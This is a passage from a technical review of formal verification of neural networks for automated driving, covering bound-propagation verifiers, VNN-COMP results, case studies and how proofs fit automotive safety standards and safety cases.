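The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1. Since z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, the verifier can replace those outputs with their own lines, and repeat this back to the pixels. This gives a linear function of the pixels that the network's output never exceeds. Its maximum is easy to find, because each pixel takes its largest permitted value if its coefficient is positive and its smallest if it is negative.

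The choice of α affects the lower limit. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier computes a lower limit for n − 0.5z. With α = 0 or α = 1, the limit is −0.5. With α = 0.5, it is 0, which is the true minimum.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual comparison of verification tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes the lines by gradient ascent, a method like the one used to train networks. If the limits are still too loose, it splits unstable neurons into their two cases and computes new lines for each. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

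The lines preserve some relations between neurons because they are all functions of the same pixels. For the two neurons in the first section that are never positive together, separate ranges allow a sum of 2, while the lines give the correct limit of 1. Like the difference constraints for the Audi network, these relations exclude impossible combinations of values. But the verifier derives them from the weights, so they hold for every image in the input set.

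Separate lines for each neuron can still lose information. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

- n1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- n2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

Both weighted sums range from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are n1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and n2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding them gives n1 + n2 ≤ x1 + 2, which allows a sum of 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, the lines allow both neurons to output 1.5, although both actually output 1.

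A joint constraint on the two neurons, n1 + n2 ≤ x1 + 1, is tighter. Checking the four corners of the input square is enough to prove it, because n1 + n2 is convex and the right-hand side is linear. Both sides equal 2 at the two corners where x1 = 1, and 0 at the two where x1 = −1.

| Description of the two neurons | Largest sum n1 + n2 |
|---|---|
| A separate range for each | 4 |
| Separate lines for each ReLU | 3 |
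| The joint constraint | 2 |
| The network itself | 2 |

If the risk condition is "n1 + n2 is at least 2.5", the joint constraint completes the proof immediately. With the separate lines, the solver has to split both neurons and check three cases. But a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs, so a verifier can use joint constraints for only some of them. α,β-CROWN adds constraints of this kind, called cutting planes, to tighten its limits.

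### Shared sums in binarized networks

Relations between neurons can also make the verification problem smaller. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues did this for binarized networks, in which every weight and neuron output is either +1 or −1. These networks need little power, so they suit the small processors built into vehicles and other devices.

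With +1 encoded as 1 and −1 as 0, a binarized neuron compares each input with its weight and outputs 1 if at least half of the inputs match. The whole network can then be represented as a digital circuit. Cheng and colleagues translated the circuit and the risk condition into a formula whose variables are all true or false, and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true.

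Two neurons with the same weights for some of their inputs get the same number of matches there, so the circuit can count those matches once for both. In an example from the paper, three neurons have these weights:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 3 agree on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, which saves four comparisons. Neurons 1 and 2 agree on inputs 0, 2 and 3, but the weight of neuron 2 for input 3 already belongs to the first group, so this pair saves only two more. The circuit now makes 12 comparisons instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues proved that finding even the single best group is NP-hard, so their program uses a quick search that may miss it.

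They tested the method on networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The risk condition was that two classes, such as "stop" and "priority road", both get a high score for the same image. The table shows six of the 13 queries, each with a time limit of 90 minutes.

| Network | Inputs | Inner neurons | Both scores at least | Result | Time without factoring | Time with factoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
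| Digits | 784 | 3 × 100 | 60% | counterexample | time-out | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits | 784 | 3 × 100 | 90% | proved impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Signs | 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 40% | counterexample | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Signs | 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | time-out | time-out |
| Signs | 2,352 | 3 × 500 | 95% | proved impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Signs | 2,352 | 3 × 1,000 | 40% | counterexample | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

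Factoring at least halved the solving time in most cases and made the largest network manageable. But ten of the 13 queries ended with a counterexample and only two with a proof, and one of those proofs took longer with factoring. For the network with 3,000 inner neurons, the solver found only counterexamples. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method can find faults in networks with thousands of neurons than that it can prove their absence.

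The two proofs cover every possible black-and-white or coarsely coloured image, which is unusual for a network that takes pixels as input. However, the results may depend little on the image. In the network with 500 neurons per layer, a class's score is the number of neurons in the last inner layer that match that class's weights. Where the weights of two classes differ, a neuron can match only one of them. If they differ for d neurons, the two scores add up to at most 1,000 − d, so both can reach 475 only if d is 50 or less. The weights for two different signs probably differ for more than 50 neurons, in which case the last layer alone prevents both scores from reaching 475. The paper does not report the weights.

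In *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) later used an integer-programming encoding to verify binarized networks that recognise digits or help aircraft avoid collisions. They suggest that the shorter verification times might justify the extra difficulty of training them.

### Attempts on driving networks

AIDOaRt, a European research project with 32 partner organisations, illustrates how much larger industrial object detectors were in 2022 than the networks used to test verifiers. One of its case studies was an electronic rear-view mirror from the Italian company Abinsula, with four cameras that each deliver images of 1920 × 1080 pixels. In *Verification of Neural Networks: Challenges and Perspectives in the AIDOaRt Project*, Eramo, Fanni and colleagues (2022) considered the object detector YOLO nearly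 ideal for the task. Its latest version at the time had 109 convolutional layers, compared with 11 in the networks from the 2021 verification competition.

Eramo and colleagues reported no proof and concluded that the tools were far from able to support such a detector. They planned to remove less important parts of the network, store its weights with fewer digits, or verify only the parts that matter most for the task. The last option would again produce proofs about only part of a network.

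In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) at Maynooth University used a much smaller network and took verification into account from the start. They placed a small robot car at various positions on a track of Lego road plates and labelled the centre of the path in 385 images from its camera. They reduced the images to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels to make verification easier. The network has two convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 234,000 weights and biases, and outputs the two coordinates of the path's centre.

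The property was local robustness, which requires that neither coordinate change by more than δ when no pixel of an image x0 changes by more than ε. Bukhari and colleagues trained one version of the network in the usual way and another with a penalty for violating this property. For each training image, they searched for the small change that violated the property most and based the penalty on the changed image. The second version satisfied the property far more often in tests, but the penalty could not guarantee it for all small changes.

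No tool then proved the property for either version. Bukhari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN, designed mainly for classifiers, was unsuitable without modification for a network that outputs coordinates. Reluplex and another solver did not support some of the network's operations. A fourth tool stopped with an error, and a fifth returned "unknown" after five seconds.

NNV, a toolbox that computes limits on a network's outputs, placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for one image 112 pixels wide, with ε = 0.001 on a normalised scale. For the version trained with the penalty, the range was 8 to 107. With ε = 0.01, the range covered the full width of the image for both versions.

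This calculation was too coarse to prove anything useful. Bukhari and colleagues interpret these ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but that does not follow, because the ranges may include many outputs that the network cannot produce.

Some of the difficulty came from the choice to use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and to end the network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN supports both. *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks* (Grimm, Tollner and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying networks with smooth activation functions by solving a system of nonlinear equations. Automated vehicles are one motivation for the method.

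In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues at the University of Genoa, working with Audi and a university in Madrid, checked a network that parks a simulated car. The network reads 61 laser distance measurements and some vehicle signals from five successive moments, and it outputs the throttle, brake, steering and gear direction. Because this input is much smaller than a camera image, a solver can analyze the whole network without a cut layer.

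The researchers chose three situations with a risk of collision and wrote two risk conditions for each. One condition was a throttle of at least 0.9 combined with strong left steering, almost no braking and forward gear. Marabou, the solver that Prophecy also uses, reported that all six undesired outputs were unreachable.

These results are weaker than they sound because each situation was a single recorded moment from a successful parking manoeuvre. Bellotti and colleagues leave proofs for ranges of inputs to future work. If every query fixed all the inputs, as seems to be the case, Marabou only confirmed that one known output lay outside the undesired range, which running the network once would also have shown. The paper does not report the network's size or the solving times.

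Bellotti and colleagues also added random noise to the laser measurements and ran each check 1,000 times. With this noise, the network produced some of the undesired outputs, in 11% of cases for the condition described above. With stronger noise, it often kept the car stationary. These runs tested only individual inputs, so they do not rule out undesired outputs for the inputs between them.

### What solvers could settle in 2026

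The verification competition VNN-COMP gives a better picture of what current tools can do, because the organisers run all of them on equally expensive hardware. In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The year before, there were 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

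α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on which queries people submitted. The results for four benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Images from networks trained for robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
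| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The first row shows progress since 2017 most clearly. Katz and colleagues needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks. The 2026 tools had a time limit of less than two minutes per query, and three of the tools settled all 186 queries.

The photograph classifiers in the second row have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the images have 32 × 32 pixels. This benchmark excludes queries that simple bounds can prove, so 80% is probably a low estimate for ordinary images. *SuperSimple*, a basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting neurons, proved 544 queries across the competition, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Because selection like this removes easy queries, the gap probably overstates how much splitting helps on a typical problem.

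For the third row, the organisers chose a mixture of easy and hard queries. One of the underlying networks classifies 83.54% of its test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.04% that the answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255, or two brightness steps. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, up to 14% of the queries for any one network timed out.

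Two benchmarks cover the kind of perception used in cars. One consists of three binarized classifiers for German traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Its 45 queries use only nine photographs, three per network, and allow each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. The network with only binary parameters recognises 81.54% of the German test signs, while the other two recognise about 95% and 96%.

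The other is a version of YOLO that the α,β-CROWN team made much smaller for verification. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, about 1/770 of the number in an image from the electronic rear-view mirror. A query holds if at least one predicted box still reports the same object with enough confidence under every permitted change to the pixels. The rule allows extra boxes where there is no object.

That these benchmarks were included shows that tools can now load such networks and try to verify them. The overall scores compare each tool with the best one, so they do not show how many of the traffic-sign or YOLO queries any tool settled. A high overall score is not evidence that a tool can verify the full-size detector in a car.

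Tools also still make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Some errors come from faulty output files rather than faulty reasoning. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the longer term, the organisers want to require any tool that reports that a property holds to supply a proof that another program can check.

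### Stable answers and rules about the scene

Most proofs that start from pixels concern local robustness, which does not guarantee that the output is correct. The property for the Lego track compares the network's output for a changed image with its output for the original, not with the true centre of the path, so a network with a consistent error would satisfy it.

The permitted pixel changes are also much smaller than those a car encounters. A car on a motorway can move more than three metres between two images, which shifts lane markings by several pixels and changes the pixels along their edges by far more than two brightness steps. A proof for one image will therefore rarely cover the next. The queries in MetaRoom, a competition benchmark for indoor robots, cover camera movement instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

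An engineer can give a network's outputs some meaning without much difficulty. In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) group answers by how serious it would be to confuse them. In their example, the computed score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier cannot determine which sign the network will report, but it can prove that the answer is one of these two and not an ordinary speed limit. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which confusions are tolerable depends on the analyst's judgement. The input set in this example is still one photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

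The competition's benchmark of generated vehicle images comes closer to a rule about the scene. A generator network turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must stay within a narrow range around the distance given to the generator. The generator has the same advantage and limited coverage as the decoder in *Generate and Verify*. A counterexample may also occur because the generated image shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

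Greater solver capacity would remove the size problem but not the specification problem, because an engineer would still have to specify which images show a right bend. A characterizer or a separate specification network could do this, but the proof would then depend on how reliably it recognises bends.

VNN-LIB 2.0, the query format that the competition introduced in 2026, allows a property to refer to several networks at once, so an engineer can state a rule that combines a driving network with a specification network. This makes the rule easier to give to a solver, but the engineer still needs a correct specification network.

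With more capacity, solvers could handle larger specification networks and more detailed generators, which would still help with rules about the scene. They could also handle an earlier cut layer, where a characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes might succeed.

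## What these proofs contribute to an automotive safety case

A carmaker that has proved a rule about a network must still argue that the car is acceptably safe. This argument, called the safety case, starts from the accidents the car might cause and works down to evidence such as test reports, reviews and proofs. Several standards describe what a safety case must cover, and researchers at fortiss and Continental have published templates for one that include formal verification.

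### The standards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a defective memory chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the car is exposed to it, how severe the harm could be and how well a driver could still control the car. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) points out that the requirements for software include code inspections and measurements of how much of the code the tests execute. An engineer learns little about a trained network from either, because its behaviour depends on its weights.

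ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but do not perform well enough. If a car steers left in a right bend because a bit flipped in memory, the error falls under ISO 26262. The same error falls under ISO 21448 if all the hardware and code worked but the network had learned too little about wet bends. Formal proofs about a trained network mainly concern errors in what the network has learned.

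ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both standards to AI. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a preliminary kind of standard, and has listed it as due for revision since February 2026. The specification refers to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and its final draft contains a gap analysis for machine learning based on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262.

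ISO explains in the document's introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. Formal verification does not appear in any heading in its table of contents.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the verification requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functions. A proof can contribute to both, but the more specific requirements concern tests, such as how to choose test cases and when a test counts as passed.

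ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, deals with formal proof directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is 23 pages long and applies to any industry. It describes the procedure in three steps: model the network, write the requirement as mathematics, and apply a method such as a solver, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It distinguishes four kinds of property:

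- **Stability:** the output stays the same for every input in a set, for example when someone rotates a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees.
- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a stated threshold.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that influence the output most are the ones an expert would expect, such as the pixels of the wheels when the network recognises a vehicle.
- **Reachability:** over several steps, a system controlled by the network avoids a set of failure states or reaches a set of goal states.

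Checking cruise controllers against a set of safe states resembles reachability. The rule "never steer far left in a right bend" is closest to sensitivity, which can include showing that an output stays within bounds. But the standard requires clearly defined attributes for the set of inputs, and according to the standard, meaningful limits are harder to define when single inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own. It also presents formal methods as a complement to statistical tests.

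ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) gives guidance on verifying AI systems with formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO's page lists it as "under publication", with a date of October 2025. A bookseller's summary of the ISO/IEC draft lists ISO 26262 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. The summary is weak evidence of what ISO 26262 requires, and it does not explain how to apply the recommendation to trained weights.

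### Two templates in goal structuring notation

Goal structuring notation shows a safety argument as a diagram. Goals are claims, such as "the network is robust". Strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions appear beside the claims that need them. A reader can use the diagram to find every claim that loses support if a piece of evidence is wrong, although the diagram does not make a weak argument valid.

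Cheng and colleagues published the fortiss template with their toolbox *nn-dependability-kit*, and Schwalbe and Schels published the Continental template with their work on concepts. Both groups present their diagrams as incomplete.

| | fortiss | Continental |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The network functions correctly | The system based on the network is acceptably safe to operate |
| How the claim breaks down | By phase: data preparation, training, testing, operation | By hazard, then by network fault that could lead to it |
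| What formal verification supports | The network generalises correctly, as judged by a specification | The network uses correct concepts and relations |
| Other evidence for the same branch | Performance tests, and tests with disturbances such as haze or noise | Analysis of what the network pays attention to, and rules extracted from it |
| Runtime monitoring | A separate branch for operation | Not named, but fits the claim that engineers detect and mitigate remaining faults |

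The fortiss template assumes that the hardware and software have no faults and that engineers can formally specify their knowledge of the driving task. The second assumption holds for a network that takes a list of vehicles as input. Meeting it is most of the difficulty for a camera network, because the specification of "right bend" is itself a trained classifier.

The fortiss diagram puts formal verification and monitoring in separate branches, but in the Audi work the proof depends on the monitor. A diagram for such a proof needs to include the recorded region as an assumption, supported by its own evidence. An annex of ISO's final draft provides for this with "assurance claim points", places in the diagram where a separate small argument supports an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

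Continental's template starts from hazards, which makes it easier to see why a rule matters. It also requires more than correct outputs. Schwalbe and Schels argue that driving images are too varied for tests alone to be enough, and that a safety case therefore needs evidence of a sensible internal structure, meaning one that experts judge beneficial or necessary for the task.

A proof of the right-bend rule supports this only in part, because a network that steers right in every situation would satisfy the rule without using the direction of the bend. The template has a separate goal, "NN uses essential concepts", which engineers would have to support with other evidence, for example by measuring how strongly the concept influences the output.

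### From a hazard to a proof

Hawkins uses a stop-sign detector to show how to derive a network's requirements from a hazard. In his example, published by the British Standards Institution, the engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use this figure, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to derive the first requirement, which is that the detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A second requirement covers false detections, and a third is that the sign's position must be correct to within 1.2 metres.

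The engineers then combine all three into one score, mean average precision, and require the network to reach at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins notes that they must justify this threshold by showing that a network that reaches it also meets the original three requirements.

The same method leads to the right-bend rule. The steps below are an illustration, because Cheng and colleagues did not publish a hazard analysis for the Audi network.

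1. **Hazard.** The car leaves its lane on the left in a right bend and hits a vehicle in the next lane.
2. **Requirement for the car.** It stays in its lane unless it is changing lanes on purpose.
3. **Requirement for the network.** In a right bend, it never suggests a waypoint far to the left.
4. **Formal rule.** If the characterizer outputs 1, the waypoint is at most 3 metres to the left of the car.
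5. **Proof.** No list of cut-layer values inside the recorded region breaks the formal rule.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the first step to other standards, and the solver deals only with the last. Engineers have to justify everything in between.

A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side. The formal rule's limit of 3 metres permits a waypoint 2.9 metres to the left, which is in the next lane, so the proof does not establish the requirement for the car. A limit of 0.5 metres would be closer to the requirement but harder to prove, and Cheng and colleagues could not prove even that their network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right bend.

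The car's path also depends on more than one waypoint. A controller may smooth out a single bad waypoint but follow ten in a row. The engineers would need a model of the controller and the car to determine how many bad waypoints lead to the hazard.

### Evidence beside the proof

Five further claims have to hold before the right-bend proof can support anything in a safety case.

| Claim | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
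|---|---|
| The characterizer recognises right bends | The share it misses on roads and in weather that its training data did not include |
| The recorded region covers the operational design domain | The share of images from new drives that fall inside it, for each type of road and weather |
| The monitor detects every departure from the region, and the car reacts safely | Reviews and tests of the monitor's code, and measured reaction times |
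| The solver's answer is correct | A certificate that a separate program can check, or the same answer from an independent solver |
| The processor in the car computes what the solver analysed | A limit on the difference between the two, and a risk condition with a larger margin |

The monitor is the easiest of these to handle under ISO 26262. It compares numbers with stored limits, so engineers can inspect its code and test every branch. Borg and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, the safety cage, in which a simple monitor checks a complex function and triggers a safe action when necessary. The monitor could then meet a high integrity level, while the complex function would need only ordinary quality management.

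A proof would strengthen this arrangement because it limits what the network can do when the monitor raises no alarm, but only for the proved rule. Monitors for neuron values miss many wrong answers, so the absence of an alarm does not justify relaxing the requirements for the network in general.

A solver's mistake matters most when it wrongly reports a property as "proved", because a proof for a large network, unlike a counterexample, is too long to check by hand. Solvers do make mistakes, as the 2026 verification competition showed. A carmaker would have to apply the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on confidence in software tools to the solver as well.

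Rounding errors in the car's processor are less of a problem for a proof that starts at an inner layer than for one that starts at the pixels. The monitor checks the cut-layer values computed by that processor, so rounding in the earlier layers does not invalidate the assumption about the region. Engineers need to limit the rounding error only in the last few layers. If that error can move the waypoint by at most 1 centimetre, they can prove a limit of 2.99 metres to obtain one of 3 metres in the car. They should also measure the characterizer's accuracy on values from the car's processor, because a bend near the characterizer's decision boundary might be recognised on the office computers but missed in the car.

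Further training of the earlier layers invalidates several rows of the table, because the engineers then need a new region, characterizer and proof. Under ISO/PAS 8800, retraining, revalidation and renewed approval are part of operating the car, and a manufacturer that updates its network every few months has to plan for this work each time.

### What a proof adds to tests

One reason to use proofs is that tests leave out many situations. Hawkins's example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. This gives 1,728 combinations, not all of which can occur. The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class, so it could not contain every combination for every sign even if the images were spread evenly. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, but these also cover only a sample of the possible situations.

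Proofs can also reveal a bad network that looks good in tests. The solver found large differences among the 2017 motion predictors that were not apparent from their shared training data. Hawkins's engineers train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They could add a solver's result as another criterion. The proof would then be useful even if the assessor gave it no weight.

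Writing a formal rule also exposes unclear requirements. One requirement in Hawkins's example is that, where no stop sign exists, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows a false detection in 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the network must avoid false detections in at least 99% of such frames. An engineer entering the requirement into a solver would have to choose between the two readings.

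However, the rules are narrow. The vehicle selector can satisfy its rule and still choose a vehicle in the wrong lane, and the right-bend rule permits every error except steering far left. Engineers can add more rules, but only for dangers they have thought of. Tests on recorded drives depend less on foresight, since they can reveal errors that nobody anticipated.

The specification of a camera rule is also learned, so it can be wrong. For example, the concept embeddings for pedestrians' body parts matched the labelled areas poorly. Even if a separate network provides the specification, someone has to measure how often that network is wrong.

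A proof also does not estimate the overall risk, whereas the stop-sign requirements began with an acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles. One can try to derive such a number from the right-bend proof. As long as the monitor raises no alarm and the other claims in the table hold, the network can suggest steering far left in a right bend only if the characterizer misses that bend. If the characterizer misses at most one right bend in 10,000, the network makes the dangerous suggestion in at most one right bend in 10,000.

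The engineers would need about 30,000 independent right bends without a miss to support that figure with 95% confidence. But they could also run the driving network on the same bends. If it never suggests steering far left, they can claim the same limit without a characterizer, a region or a solver. For a camera network, the proof therefore does not reduce the amount of test data needed if the safety case requires only this limit.

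The proof is more useful when the mix of situations changes. A failure rate measured in tests applies only to driving similar to the sample, and the actual rate may rise if the car encounters more snow or a new kind of road surface. The proof still holds for every recognised bend inside the region, however rare that kind of bend was in the sample. The characterizer is again the weak point, because it may miss more bends in snow.

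When a network takes a list of vehicles as input, an inequality defines "vehicle on the left", so nobody has to estimate how often that label is right. The proof then limits the network's output for every list in the input set, however often each traffic situation occurs. The safety case still needs a failure rate for the detector that produces the list, but not an estimate of how often the network breaks the proved rule.

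### Practitioners' views and industrial use

Borg and colleagues documented what practitioners thought when this research began. Their project, with partners including Volvo, held six workshops with Swedish automotive experts, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. The respondents were volunteers recruited through contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning, so the results describe this group rather than the industry.

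Only 10 of the 49 respondents believed that their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Respondents found simulated test cases the most promising remedy, and 18 rated them "extremely promising". Simulated test cases and formal methods had the same median rating, "moderately promising", which is one step lower on the scale. Probabilistic methods ranked last.

The workshop participants did not know whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a software unit or a larger component, whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, or what complete test coverage meant for a network. Some asked for a formal or semi-formal notation for requirements. Defining verifiable requirements appeared to be among the greatest challenges, and none of the solutions in the reviewed papers addressed this challenge. ISO/PAS 8800, published later, includes an annex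 on identifying software units in systems with neural networks.

According to Cheng and colleagues, a proprietary version of the fortiss toolbox helped improve the quality of an Audi component for motorway manoeuvres at level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. Audi and the supplier DENSO also funded research projects with fortiss. The toolbox measures data coverage and monitors neuron values as well as producing proofs, so its use at Audi does not show that a proof formed part of the component's safety case. Cheng and colleagues do not describe an assessor's view of such a proof.

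Hawkins's 2025 example includes formal verification in an argument based on ISO/PAS 8800. The engineers test a stop-sign detector in fog with DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification. The selected network keeps its mean average precision at 0.9 or higher up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not separate the proved part of this result from the tested part. Even if a solver has proved something about each image, a mean over a set of images is still a measurement on those images. He wrote the example to illustrate one pass through the standard's process, so it shows where an engineer could place such evidence, but not that a manufacturer has used it to get a car approved.
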